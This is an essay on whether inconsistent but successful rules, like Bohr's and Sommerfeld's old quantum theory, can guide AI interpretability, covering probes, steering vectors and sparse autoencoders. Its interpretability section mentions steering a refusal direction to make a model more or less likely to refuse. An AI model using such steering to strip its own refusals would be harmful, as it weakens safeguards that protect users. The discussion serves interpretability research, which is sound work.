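# Can inconsistent but working rules guide AI interpretability before a theory exists? The Bohr–Sommerfeld atom as a test

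## The question, the old quantum theory and interpretability in brief

Scientists sometimes work for years with rules that give good answers but are inconsistent, and they must decide how far to rely on them. A well-known example is the old quantum theory, the atomic physics of about 1900 to 1925. Physicists added rules containing a new constant of nature to classical mechanics and calculated the colours of light that atoms give off. Some of their results were exact and others were badly wrong. The rules also contradicted accepted physics and arguably one another. In 1925 a consistent theory, quantum mechanics, began to replace them.

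Researchers in AI interpretability, who study what goes on inside neural networks, seem to be in a similar position. They use heuristics, which are rules that give good results but that no accepted theory justifies. If the physics of 1913–1925 holds lessons about when to trust heuristics, they would be useful now. But the similarity may be superficial, and whether it is depends largely on what exactly is wrong with each set of rules.

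### Atoms, spectra and the quantum rules

A spectrum is the pattern that appears when a prism or similar instrument spreads light by colour. Hot iron gives a continuous band, while a tube of glowing hydrogen gives separate bright lines. In the visible range, hydrogen has one red line, one blue-green line and a few violet ones, always at the same wavelengths. Every other element has its own set of lines. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found a simple formula for the hydrogen lines, but nobody could explain why it worked.

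Classical physics also could not explain why atoms are stable, which was a worse problem than the spectral lines. Ernest Rutherford concluded in 1911 that an atom has a small, positively charged nucleus, which leaves the much lighter electrons outside it. The nucleus attracts the electrons, so they must either orbit it or fall in. But an orbiting electron is constantly accelerating, and in classical electrodynamics an accelerating charge radiates. The electron should therefore lose energy and spiral into the nucleus, on a classical calculation within roughly a hundred-billionth of a second. Its orbital frequency would rise smoothly as it fell, so the atom would emit a continuous range of colours. *The Birth of Quantum Mechanics* (Küçük, 2025) states that the system has no stable classical solution.

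The way out came from heat radiation. Classical theory gives every frequency of radiation in a hot cavity the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. There are infinitely many frequencies, so the total energy comes out infinite. In 1900 Max Planck derived a formula that fitted the measurements by using energy steps of size hν, where ν is the frequency and h is the constant that now has his name. If an oscillator can have only the energies 0, hν, 2hν and so on, its average energy is

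hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1).

At low frequencies this is close to kT, as before. At high frequencies it is nearly zero, because even the first step takes more energy than the heat can usually supply. The total is therefore finite.

Niels Bohr applied the idea to the atom in 1913. He postulated that an electron can occupy certain orbits, called stationary states, without radiating, and that the atom emits light only when the electron jumps from one stationary state to another. The light's frequency ν follows from the energy difference between the two states, hν = E₁ − E₂. Because the atom has a fixed set of energies, it emits only a fixed set of frequencies, which appear as spectral lines.

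Arnold Sommerfeld and others generalized this into the Bohr–Sommerfeld rules. One first solves the classical problem. Then, for each coordinate q that repeats periodically, with momentum p, one computes the phase integral ∮p dq over one full period and keeps only the motions for which it is a whole multiple of h. The easiest case is a weight on a spring. Its motion traces an ellipse in the plane with axes q and p, and the phase integral is the area of that ellipse, E/ν. Setting E/ν = nh gives E = nhν, which is Planck's energy levels again.

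Modern quantum mechanics gives (n + ½)hν for the same system. So the old rule puts every level half a step too low, but it gets the gaps between levels exactly right, and a spectrum depends only on the gaps. Physicists later used quantum mechanics to derive a corrected rule that includes the missing half. They call this the semiclassical approximation.

Two further principles helped physicists extend the recipe. Paul Ehrenfest's adiabatic principle was that slow changes to a system turn allowed motions into other allowed motions, so physicists could start from a solved case and deform it into an unsolved one. Bohr's correspondence principle required quantum results to match classical ones when the quantum numbers (the n above) are large, and physicists later used it to guess new formulas. The main dates below follow Küçük and Duncan and Janssen (2020), in *Quantization Conditions, 1900–1927*.

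| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1900 | Planck uses steps of hν to count the states of his oscillators, but still lets their energies vary continuously. |
| 1905–06 | Albert Einstein proposes that light itself comes in quanta, and then shows that Planck's derivation works only if the oscillator energies are whole multiples of hν. |
| 1911 | Planck partly retreats. In his "second theory" oscillators absorb energy continuously and release it only in whole steps. |
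| 1913 | Bohr publishes his hydrogen atom and recovers Balmer's formula. |
| 1915–16 | Sommerfeld introduces phase integrals and elliptical orbits, and finds a formula for the fine structure, the very close splitting of hydrogen's lines. |
| 1916 | Karl Schwarzschild and Paul Epstein calculate the Stark effect, the splitting of lines in an electric field. Ehrenfest publishes the adiabatic principle. |
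| 1918 | Bohr sets out the correspondence idea explicitly, having already used it in 1913. |
| 1921 | Rudolf Ladenburg applies quantum jumps to dispersion, the way refraction changes with the colour of light. |
| 1924 | Hendrik Kramers, Max Born, John Van Vleck and others replace classical derivatives with differences between two states. |
| 1925 | Werner Heisenberg gives up orbits and calculates with quantities that belong to pairs of states. Born and Pascual Jordan recognise these as matrices, and matrix mechanics, the first consistent quantum mechanics, follows. |

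Duncan and Janssen divide the history into two periods. Until 1925, physicists used the quantum conditions to select some of the classically possible orbits. After that, they kept the form of many classical equations, but the symbols no longer referred to orbits.

### What interpretability researchers do

A neural network computes its output from its input using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. The designers choose the procedure but not what the network learns. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compares the goal to a highly precise MRI scan of an AI model.

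Part of the motive for interpretability is to have better grounds for believing a model than its track record. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) contrasts believing a model because it has usually been right with believing it because one understands how it reached its answer. If we trust a heuristic interpretability method only because it has usually worked, we lose some of what the method was meant to add.

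The basic vocabulary is easiest to follow with one example, in which a user asks a language model how to build a bomb and the model refuses.

While the model processes the request, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. One can treat a list of d numbers as a point in d-dimensional space. The model computes its answer from these numbers, so whatever determines whether it refuses or complies must show up somewhere in them.

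A feature is a property of the input that researchers believe the network represents internally, for instance that the request is harmful. The term has no agreed definition, which causes problems later in this report.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, features correspond to directions in the space of activations. Refusal, for example, would have a direction φ, and projecting the activations h onto φ would measure how strongly it is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two versions of the hypothesis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In the strong version, all concepts are represented this way and the activations are approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, while in the weak version only some concepts are.

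Individual neurons (single entries in the list of numbers) often respond to several things that seem unrelated, so there may be no single neuron for refusal. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network stores more features than it has neurons, letting their directions overlap slightly. The refusal direction would then involve many neurons, each of which also contributes to other features. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can respond to several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

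A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. For example, they could collect activations from harmful and harmless requests, label them, and train the probe to tell the two kinds apart. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it.

Steering vectors test more directly whether a model uses a representation. Researchers add a direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, and observe how the behaviour changes. In a 2024 experiment, Arditi and colleagues found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse. Barez and colleagues cite this experiment but warn that the model may also represent refusal in ways nobody has found yet.

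Probes need labels, so someone has to think of the property first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to work without labels. It is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. With luck, one of these directions turns out to be active mainly on requests that the model refuses. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) explains that only a few directions are allowed at a time because a large body of text covers many concepts while a single sentence contains only a few. Researchers first hoped that each direction would be a single concept, according to *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* by the interpretability company Goodfire. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a popular account, dates the loss of that early clarity to 2024–2025.

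To be useful in practice, any of these methods has to beat a baseline, which is a simpler way to do the same job. For refusal, the obvious baseline is to send the model many harmful requests and count the refusals.

### Where the comparison comes from

Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison between interpretability and the Bohr–Sommerfeld atom, though several works come near it.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in its choice of science. Simon, Kunin and colleagues expect a theory of how networks learn that resembles the branches of mechanics, and they list Planck's law and the hydrogen atom among their examples from physics. They also note that technology has often come before theory, as steam engines came before thermodynamics. But they list the hydrogen atom as a problem with a clean solution, and do not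 draw on the years when physicists solved it with rules they could not justify.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, call the basic units of a network's knowledge and skill "quanta", by analogy with Planck's energy steps. In their model a network has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first, so many small jumps average out to smooth progress. They found this pattern on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks. In real language models, most predictions improved at several model sizes rather than at just one. The analogy is about discreteness only. *QLENS* (2025) draws analogies for transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, from the mathematics of the finished theory, quantum mechanics. Neither paper draws on the history of how that theory developed.

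Others have drawn the same lesson from different cases. A post on an AI safety forum likens today's interpretability researchers to the Bell Labs group that worked out the physics of semiconductors in the 1940s, after colleagues had noticed a piece of cracked silicon that passed current in only one direction. Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, defends research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) by arguing that science advances through ideas that turn out to be partly right. One of Shimi's examples is Copernicus, whose astronomy at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. Bohr's case is nearly the reverse, because his model predicted well from the start and its problems were in its premises. The hard part is telling a productive mistake from an ordinary one while it is still in use, and Shimi's essay gives no way to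 do that.

People often call interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes. The idea goes back to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn and means that researchers have no shared framework yet. People disagree about whether the label fits interpretability, but it does not fit the physics of 1913, because Bohr's generation had a shared framework, though it was failing.

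### Three kinds of defect

Complaints that a theory "has no foundations" conflate three problems. A theory can be incomplete, leaving open questions it ought to answer. It can conflict with another accepted theory, in which case at least one of the two is false somewhere. Or it can contradict itself. Self-contradiction is the most serious in principle, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. A valid derivation from the theory then doesn't guarantee that its conclusion is true, and the user needs some other way to judge which premise to apply where.

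Critics can fairly say that the Bohr–Sommerfeld atom was incomplete and inconsistent with well-tested physics. It was incomplete because Bohr could not explain what happens during a jump between stationary states. An article in New Humanist compares him in this respect to Darwin, who proposed natural selection without knowing the mechanism of inheritance. The comparison is too generous, because Darwin's theory was only incomplete, whereas Bohr's also conflicted with classical electrodynamics, which requires an orbiting electron to radiate. In Bohr's theory, an electron in a stationary state does not radiate.

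Self-contradiction is harder to establish. Bohr calculated orbits using the electrical attraction between nucleus and electron, which is part of classical electrodynamics, but set aside that theory's radiation law. His theory contradicts itself if it includes all of classical electrodynamics, but if his postulates replace the radiation law inside the atom, it only conflicts with a separate theory. The Stark effect is a clearer example. Duncan and Janssen explain that imposing the quantum conditions in different coordinates gave the same energies but differently shaped orbits. For anyone who believed in the orbits, the same rule therefore gave incompatible pictures of the same atom.

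Interpretability researchers generally accept that their account of neural networks is incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe the field's core hypotheses as not yet rigorously proven, and Simon and colleagues list assumptions that researchers often leave implicit, including that features are directions and that each feature matters for only a small fraction of inputs. Bohr's atom was notorious for conflicting with accepted theory. Interpretability mostly avoids this problem because there is no established theory of trained networks to conflict with. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight and activation in a network, while no physicist could observe an electron so completely, and they attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity.

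Critics do allege a clash between assumptions and results. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cast doubt on the belief that SAEs can find a unique and complete list of features. Barez and colleagues cite several representations that do not fit the description of features as single directions. A researcher who accepts those counterexamples and still relies on the strong linear hypothesis holds incompatible beliefs, and this is the nearest thing in the field to internal inconsistency. Adopting the weak version of the hypothesis removes the contradiction, but the weak version does not indicate which concepts a linear method will miss.

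Interpretability also faces a complaint of vagueness, which hardly applies to Bohr. Leask and colleagues use "feature" for a property of the input, while Barez and colleagues use it for a geometric structure in the activations. Williams and colleagues trace this confusion to a failure to separate what a representation is about from what carries it inside the model. In the discussion of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant remarks that people often left the feature hypothesis fairly vague, which makes it hard to disprove. The participant adds that one could perhaps rescue it from counterexamples by "adding a lot of epicycles" (the extra circles astronomers used to patch the old model of the planets).

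Vagueness is probably a worse defect than inconsistency when deciding whether to trust a rule. No physicist could reconcile the premises of the Bohr–Sommerfeld rules, but the rules gave numerical wavelengths that spectroscopists could check. Simon and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. When a refusal direction fails on a new kind of request, researchers may have picked the wrong direction, or refusal may not be a direction at all. The hypothesis that refusal is a direction is usually stated too vaguely to settle which.

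## Bohr's hydrogen atom, 1913: reasoning from premises that conflict

In *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules* (1913), Bohr calculated the hydrogen spectrum in a few lines of algebra. The steps of the calculation show which parts of classical physics he used and which part he set aside. Philosophers still disagree about whether he was reasoning from a contradiction.

### From a classical orbit to the red line

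Hydrogen has one electron, with mass m and charge −e, and a nucleus with charge +e. Suppose the electron moves at speed v on a circle of radius r. The electrical attraction, which is e²/r² in the units of the time, has to supply the force that keeps the electron on the circle:

e²/r² = mv²/r.

Any radius satisfies this equation for some speed. Bohr's quantum condition picks out particular circles, those on which the angular momentum mvr is a whole multiple of h/2π:

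mvr = nh/2π, with n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

On a circle the phase integral ∮p dq is 2π times the angular momentum, so this is the simplest case of what became the Bohr–Sommerfeld rules. Combining the two equations gives the allowed radii,

r = n²h²/(4π²me²),

and the smallest of them is about 0.053 nanometres. The kinetic energy is e²/2r and the potential energy is −e²/r, so the total is −e²/2r. Putting in the allowed radii gives

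E = −2π²me⁴/(n²h²) = −13.6 eV/n².

An electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains from a potential difference of one volt. The minus sign means that it takes 13.6 eV to pull an electron in the lowest state out of the atom.

The last step is the rule for the light, hν = E_i − E_f, where i and f label the initial and final states. For the jump from n = 3 to n = 2 the energies are −1.51 eV and −3.40 eV. The difference is 1.89 eV, which corresponds to a frequency of 4.57 × 10¹⁴ per second and a wavelength of 656 nm. Hydrogen's red line is at 656 nm. In general,

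ν = (2π²me⁴/h³)(1/n_f² − 1/n_i²).

Setting n_f = 2 gives Balmer's formula, and n_f = 3 gives a series that Friedrich Paschen had already observed in the infrared. Bohr expected further series in the extreme ultraviolet and the far infrared.

Bohr's formula matched the measured spectrum less closely in 1913 than it does with modern constants. He calculated 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second for the factor in front of the bracket, while the measured spectrum gave 3.290 × 10¹⁵, about 6% more. He correctly attributed the gap to uncertainty in e, m and h. He had to calculate m from the measured ratio e/m, so his result depended on the fifth power of e and the inverse cube of h. His values of e and h were both about 2% too low. The error in e alone lowers the result by about 10%, while the error in h raises it by about 6%.

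### Using large orbits to fix the condition

The angular-momentum condition looks arbitrary, but Bohr
started from a different assumption, that the energy W released when the nucleus captures an electron is nh times half the orbital frequency ω. He used half as a kind of average, since the electron's frequency is zero when it is far away and ω once it is captured. Later in the same paper he replaced this guess with a better argument.

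Suppose we know only that W = cnhω, where c is some constant. Bohr showed that W must have this form if the result is to look like Balmer's formula. Classical mechanics relates W to ω for any orbit around the nucleus, and combining the two relations gives

W = π²me⁴/(2c²n²h²) and ω = π²me⁴/(2c³n³h³).

When the electron drops by one step, from n to n − 1, and n is large, the difference 1/(n − 1)² − 1/n² is close to 2/n³. The frequency of the light is then close to π²me⁴/(c²n³h³), which is 2c times the orbital frequency. In classical electrodynamics a circling charge emits light at exactly its orbital frequency, and experiments agreed with the classical calculation for slow vibrations. So 2c must equal 1. With c = ½, the energies are the ones derived above, and the angular momentum of a circular orbit is nh/2π.

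For small n, the frequency of the light is far from that of the starting orbit. It is 3 times the orbital frequency for the jump from n = 2 to n = 1, and 1.88 times for the red line. The ratio falls to 1.17 for the jump from 10 to 9, and to 1.015 from 100 to 99. Bohr also noticed that a drop of two or three steps between large orbits gives light at two or three times the orbital frequency. Classically, an electron on an elliptical orbit should emit these same overtones.

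This argument is much stronger than the original guess. It takes the hydrogen law's form from observation and fixes the only unknown constant in a region where physicists already trusted classical physics. Bohr thought the remaining assumptions were qualitative enough to justify expecting exact agreement with experiment. But the argument relies on the classical law that an orbiting charge radiates at its orbital frequency, and Bohr had to suspend that law for the orbits that produce the visible lines.

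### The helium ion

Physicists already knew the hydrogen formula, so a sceptic could suspect that Bohr had worked backwards from it. Helium was a better test. In the 1890s Williamina Fleming had found unfamiliar lines in the spectrum of the star ζ Puppis. Edward Pickering published them, and astronomers attributed them to an unusual form of hydrogen. In 1912 Alfred Fowler produced the lines in a laboratory tube containing both hydrogen and helium.

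Bohr assigned them to helium that has lost one of its two electrons. The remaining electron circles a nucleus of charge 2e, which makes every energy four times as large as in hydrogen, so the frequencies are

ν = 4R(1/n_f² − 1/n_i²),

where R is the factor for hydrogen. With n_f = 4 this is the same as R(1/2² − 1/(n_i/2)²). Even values of n_i then reproduce the Balmer lines, and odd values put new lines between them, which explains why the series had looked like hydrogen.

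Fowler objected that Bohr's formula did not quite fit the measurements. According to AIP's *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr’s model*, the measured ratio of the helium factor to the hydrogen factor was about 4.0016, whereas Bohr's formula gave exactly 4. The gap was four parts in ten thousand, but spectroscopists could measure wavelengths more precisely than that.

Bohr replied in October 1913 with a letter to the journal Nature, *The Spectra of Helium and Hydrogen* (1913). In the July paper he had treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy, for simplicity. In fact the electron and the nucleus both circle their common centre of mass. To allow for this one replaces m with mM/(m + M), where M is the mass of the nucleus, and the ratio becomes

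4 × (1 + m/M_H)/(1 + m/M_He).

A hydrogen nucleus is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, and a helium nucleus is 7,294 times as heavy. The ratio is therefore 4 × 1.000545/1.000137, or 4.00163, which matches the measured value to every available digit. Fowler conceded the point. When Einstein heard of the result, he called it "an enormous achievement".

Bohr's correction has no adjustable number, because the masses were already known, and it removes a simplification that he had stated openly in July, so it would be unfair to call it a fudge. It also led to a new prediction. Since the ratio is slightly more than 4, the even-numbered helium lines should lie slightly away from the Balmer lines. One should be at 656.0 nm, next to hydrogen's red line at 656.3 nm. *The Early Reception of Bohr's Atomic Theory (1913-1915)* (Kragh, 2010) describes how Evan Evans, who worked in Ernest Rutherford's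 laboratory, searched for these lines. Evans wrote that their absence would show at once that the theory was wrong, and in late 1914 he found them.

The test depended on good data. AIP calculates that the wavelengths Pickering published in 1897 would have given a ratio of 4.00101 or 4.00011, depending on which column of his table one uses. The second figure would have seemed to support the uncorrected formula and contradict the corrected one.

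### Where the premises conflict

In the July paper, Bohr wrote that his rule for the light emitted in a jump was in obvious contrast to the usual ideas of electrodynamics but seemed necessary to explain the facts.

His colleagues saw the difficulty immediately. Rutherford asked him in a letter how an electron could "decide what frequency it is going to vibrate at" when the frequency depends on where the electron will stop. Ehrenfest wrote that if this was the way to the goal, he would have to give up physics. James Jeans, who presented the theory favourably at a meeting in Birmingham that September, said the only justification for the assumptions so far was "the very weighty one of success".

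The sharpest conflict is among these three statements:

1. The electron in hydrogen's lowest state moves in a circle, so it is accelerating.
2. Every accelerating charge radiates.
3. The electron in hydrogen's lowest state does not radiate.

The first two statements imply that the electron radiates, and the third contradicts this. In ordinary logic, one can prove anything from a contradiction. For example, if the electron radiates, then either it radiates or hydrogen's red line is at 400 nm. By statement 3, the electron does not radiate, so the red line is at 400 nm. The same steps would "prove" any other wavelength. Nobody in 1913 argued like this, and the philosophical dispute is largely about why they didn't.

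### Was the theory itself inconsistent?

Ghins (2012), in *Bohr's Modelling of the Atom*, defends the view that Bohr's theory never included statement 2, since it needed only the e²/r² attraction from electrical theory. He adds that nobody has derived a contradiction from Bohr's equations alone. He accepts that this does not prove the equations consistent, but thinks the burden of proof is on those who say they are inconsistent.

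Vickers (2008), in *Bohr's Theory of the Atom*, similarly concludes that the theory became inconsistent only when physicists added Ehrenfest's adiabatic principle, which Vickers dates to 1917, the year it appeared in English. Vickers later extended the argument in a book on eight supposed cases of inconsistent science. Bangu (2014), reviewing the book in *Understanding Inconsistent Science*, counts only two clear contradictions among its cases.

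Another review, *The slaying of the iMongers* (Muller 2014), goes further and calls Bohr's theory "definitely not inconsistent". Muller argues that a new theory which succeeds where an accepted one fails must contradict the accepted one somewhere. That is true, but it offers little reassurance, because a bad new theory will also contradict the accepted one. Muller also says that Bohr did not use Newton's law of motion, but this can be right only for the jumps between orbits, since the force balance that fixes the orbits is Newton's law.

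If Ghins, Vickers and Muller are right, a physicist in 1913 could safely derive whatever followed from Bohr's own rules, and the danger came from adding other assumptions. But physicists added them all the time. Bryson Brown pointed out in 1990 that they used classical electrodynamics to describe light once it had left the atom, because they had no other theory of light waves. Bohr himself used it to fix c. The part of the theory that Ghins defends is consistent, but Bohr needed more than that to justify his condition and compare the results with a spectrum.

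In *Peter Vickers*, a review of the same book, Brown (2015) calls its conclusion "rather deflating". But the two sides largely agree about which statements conflict and how physicists used them. They disagree about whether to call the whole collection "Bohr's theory". In a separate article, *Theory Flexibility and Inconsistency in Science*, Vickers says that this question is unimportant and that we should instead ask whether physicists believed all the conflicting statements and how they managed to reason with them. Those questions are more useful to anyone who has to work with rules like Bohr's.

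### Keeping the premises apart

Brown and Priest (2015), in *Chunk and permeate II*, offer a formal account of how the reasoning worked. They divide the premises into groups ("chunks"), each of which is consistent, and apply ordinary logic within each group. Only results of specified kinds may pass ("permeate") from one group to another. For the red line, the division looks roughly like this:

| Statement | Group | May it cross? |
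|---|---|---|
| The attraction e²/r² keeps the electron on a circle | Atom | No |
| The angular momentum is nh/2π, and the electron does not radiate | Atom | No |
| The jump from n = 3 to n = 2 gives light of 4.57 × 10¹⁴ per second | Atom | Yes |
| Light of that frequency has a wavelength of 656 nm, and a grating sends it in a definite direction | Radiation | Not needed |
| Every accelerating charge radiates | Radiation | No |

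The frequency has to cross into the radiation group because spectroscopists measure the position of a line after the light has passed through an instrument, and in 1913 only classical wave theory could connect that position to a frequency. The radiation law has to stay out of the orbit's group, because applying it to the orbiting electron would imply that the atom collapses. The orbit has to stay out of the radiation group, because there one could derive that every hydrogen atom glows steadily, which is false even though it contradicts nothing else in that group.

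Brown and Priest show that we can't automatically let a statement cross whenever it is consistent with the group that receives it. Suppose someone has applied the radiation law to hydrogen, so that the radiation group contains "the electron radiates". In ordinary logic this implies "if the electron does not radiate, this tube contains one gram of hydrogen", because an if-statement with a false condition counts as true. Nothing in the atom group contradicts that sentence, so it crosses. The atom group already contains "the electron does not radiate", so it follows that the tube contains one gram of hydrogen, and the same argument can be used to show that it contains two grams.

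So people have to choose the permissions by looking at the content. The method reproduces the successful derivation only after someone has decided which results are safe to move. Bohr's large-n argument makes that decision harder. He used a consequence of the radiation law, that the light has the frequency of the orbit, in the atom group. This step is sound in the limit of large n but badly wrong at n = 1. One can write a permission that allows the step only in the limit, but knowing that this was the right permission was a large part of Bohr's achievement.

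Some critics object to any special logic for contradictions. Muller says that science would halt if contradictions stopped being a reason to change a theory, and Hadzidaki (2009), in *Bohr's Atomic Model and Paraconsistent Logic*, argues that such readings obscure how scientists reasoned. Muller's objection does not seem to apply to Brown and Priest, who keep ordinary logic inside each group and accept that physicists eventually needed a new electrodynamics. Hadzidaki's objection is stronger, because there is no sign that Bohr kept explicit lists.

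Someone using inconsistent rules today could keep such lists, though. A researcher might treat refusal as a single direction when steering a model, but accept elsewhere that the model may represent refusal in several ways. The researcher could write down in advance which conclusions from the steering work may be used in a safety argument. The list could include "Subtracting this direction reduced refusals on these prompts" but not "The model has no other way to refuse." If nobody can write the list in advance, trying to do so is still useful because it shows that the researcher is relying on judgement.

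### Accepting each premise in part

Newton da Costa and Steven French take a different approach, in which scientists accept the conflicting statements as only partially true. As Vickers (2009) explains in *Can Partial Structures Accommodate Inconsistent Science?*, a property normally either applies to a thing or does not, but da Costa and French also allow the matter to be left open. A sentence is partially true if some way of settling the open cases makes it fully true.

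A toy version of Bohr's case has two electrons, one accelerating freely in a vacuum tube and one in hydrogen's lowest state. The free electron radiates, and we leave open whether the bound one does. "Every accelerating charge radiates" is then partially true because we could answer yes, and "The bound electron does not radiate" is also partially true because we could answer no. We can't give both answers at once, so we never have to accept the contradiction.

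The definition is very permissive. Vickers shows that if we leave everything open, even flatly contradictory statements such as "something has property P" and "nothing has property P" both count as partially true. Da Costa and French can reply that partial truth comes in degrees and that a good account leaves little open. Ghins's objection is more specific to Bohr. Bohr built his theory on the assumption that the bound electron does not radiate, so he did not leave that question open.

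In practice the approach describes an attitude better than it guides a calculation. It supports using two conflicting premises without fully believing both, but it leaves open whether the radiation law holds for the orbit at n = 50.

### Checking results and amendments

The explanation in Vickers's article on theory flexibility needs no special logic. Physicists who took the quantum assumptions seriously came to regard classical electrodynamics as an approximation to some unknown theory. They knew that valid steps from approximately true premises can lead to a badly false conclusion, so they trusted a derived result less than the premises and judged it by whether it made sense and fitted experiments. They also had no reason to derive everything they could. Proving the false result that hydrogen's red line is at 400 nm, for example, requires going through an explicit contradiction, where a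 physicist would stop and go back.

This is probably the best description of what happened, and it also shows why the practice was safe. Spectroscopists could check Bohr's frequencies to several digits, so a bad derivation would not have lasted long. The same caution achieved less where experiments were less decisive. In the second and third papers of 1913, Bohr arranged the electrons of heavier atoms in rings and described chemical bonds as rings of electrons shared by two nuclei. Kragh (2013), in *The many faces of the Bohr atom*, notes that Bohr regarded his model as preliminary and began changing it at once, but did not give up the ring model for many-electron atoms until around 1920.

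In 1970 Imre Lakatos described Bohr's work as "a research programme progressing on inconsistent foundations". He judged a whole series of theories instead of single results. Hendry (1995) explains Lakatos's scheme in *Realism, History and the Quantum Theory*. A research programme has a hard core, which its supporters do not give up, and a belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they change when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if the changes keep producing new predictions and experiments confirm some of them. A change is ad hoc if it predicts nothing new, if no experiment has confirmed what it predicts, or if it fits badly with the hard core.

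Bohr's answer to Fowler does well on all three counts. He kept the stationary states and the frequency rule, and changed only the assumption of an infinitely heavy nucleus. The change predicted helium lines beside the Balmer lines, and Evans found them. To account for the motion of the nucleus, Bohr used the same ordinary mechanics he already used for stationary states. A user of questionable rules can apply this test too, by recording what happens after each failure. A method whose repairs keep predicting things that turn out to be true deserves more trust than one whose repairs only explain the last failure. But the test takes time. In October 1913 nobody could know whether Evans would find the lines, and even with a good record, we can't tell which new calculation will fail.

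### Which parts to believe

Bohr's success does not show that all his premises were true. Vickers (2012), in *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, argues that even the helium result is hard to explain by the approximate truth of the assumptions behind it. Ghins suggests believing in a property only if several independent methods of measuring it agree. The electron's charge and mass pass this test, and Ghins thinks its energy in the atom does as well. Bohr had calculated an ionisation potential of about 13 volts for hydrogen, and by 1915 he could cite direct measurements of the ionisation potentials of hydrogen and helium in support of his theory. The electron's path fails the test because nobody could follow an electron around a nucleus as astronomers follow a planet.

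The size of the orbits is an intermediate case. Observers had seen 33 Balmer lines in the light of some stars but never more than 12 in laboratory tubes, and Bohr explained this by the size of the atoms. The diameter grows as n², so at n = 33 it is about 120 nm, roughly the distance between molecules in a gas at a pressure of 0.02 mm of mercury. Only a very thin gas has room for such atoms, and only a large volume of it gives enough light to see. This was some evidence that the atoms were that large, but not that the electron moved in a circle. In quantum mechanics, the size still grows as n², but the electron has no circular orbit.

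## Sommerfeld's fine-structure formula, 1916: an exact result from a false picture

In 1887 Albert Michelson discovered that hydrogen's red line is actually two lines about 0.015 nm apart. Bohr's energy levels can't explain this, because they give the red line a single frequency. In 1916 Sommerfeld derived a formula for this fine structure by adding elliptical orbits and Einstein's relativity to Bohr's atom. Physicists still use the formula, but they have given up the orbits and now attribute much of the fine structure to the electron's spin, which nobody knew about in 1916. The case therefore counts against inferring that a method's picture of the mechanism is right because its predictions are accurate.

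### Two phase integrals and a set of ellipses

A circular orbit has only a radius, so Bohr needed only one quantum condition. An ellipse also has an eccentricity ε, which is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a very thin ellipse. If one allows ellipses but restricts only the angular momentum, the energy is −hR(1 − ε²)/n², where R is again the factor in Bohr's hydrogen formula (Eckert, 2013, *How Sommerfeld extended Bohr's model of the atom (1913-1916)*). Since ε can have any value between 0 and 1, the energy would vary continuously and there would be no sharp lines.

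Sommerfeld's solution was to impose one condition for each coordinate. The electron's position on the ellipse depends on its distance r from the nucleus and its angle φ. The momentum that goes with φ is the angular momentum p_φ, and the momentum that goes with r is p_r, the part directed away from the nucleus. The conditions are

∮p_φ dφ = n_φh and ∮p_r dr = n_rh.

The angular momentum stays constant around the orbit, so the angular integral is just 2πp_φ, and the condition is Bohr's. The radial integral measures the in-and-out motion. On a circle it is zero. On an ellipse, p_r and dr are both positive while the electron moves outwards and both negative while it moves inwards, so their product is positive all the way round. The integral comes to

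2πp_φ(1/√(1 − ε²) − 1) = n_rh.

Replacing 2πp_φ with n_φh gives √(1 − ε²) = n_φ/(n_r + n_φ). The left side is the ratio of the ellipse's width to its length, so only certain shapes are possible. Putting this into the energy gives

E = −hR/(n_r + n_φ)² = −13.6 eV/(n_r + n_φ)².

These are Bohr's levels, with n = n_r + n_φ. For n = 2 there are two orbits, a circle (n_φ = 2, n_r = 0) and an ellipse half as wide as it is long (n_φ = 1, n_r = 1). Sommerfeld excluded n_φ = 0 because the electron would run into the nucleus. The circle and the ellipse have the same energy because, in Newton's mechanics, an orbit's energy depends only on the length of its long axis. This is also why Bohr got the right levels from circles alone.

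The ellipses did not at first change any predicted frequency. Sommerfeld wanted them because a disturbance might separate energies that otherwise coincide, and he first had electric fields in mind. Duncan and Janssen note that William Wilson and Jun Ishiwara found the phase-integral rule independently, and that Planck reached an equivalent one by dividing the space of positions and momenta.

### How relativity separates the levels

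An electron in Bohr's smallest orbit moves at about 1/137 of the speed of light. This ratio, α = 2πe²/hc, is the fine-structure constant. In relativity an electron becomes harder to accelerate as it speeds up, and on an elliptical orbit it moves fastest when closest to the nucleus. As a result, the orbit doesn't quite close, and the electron traces a rosette as its point of closest approach moves forward a little each time. For hydrogen with n_φ = 1, the ellipse turns by about a hundredth of a degree per revolution.

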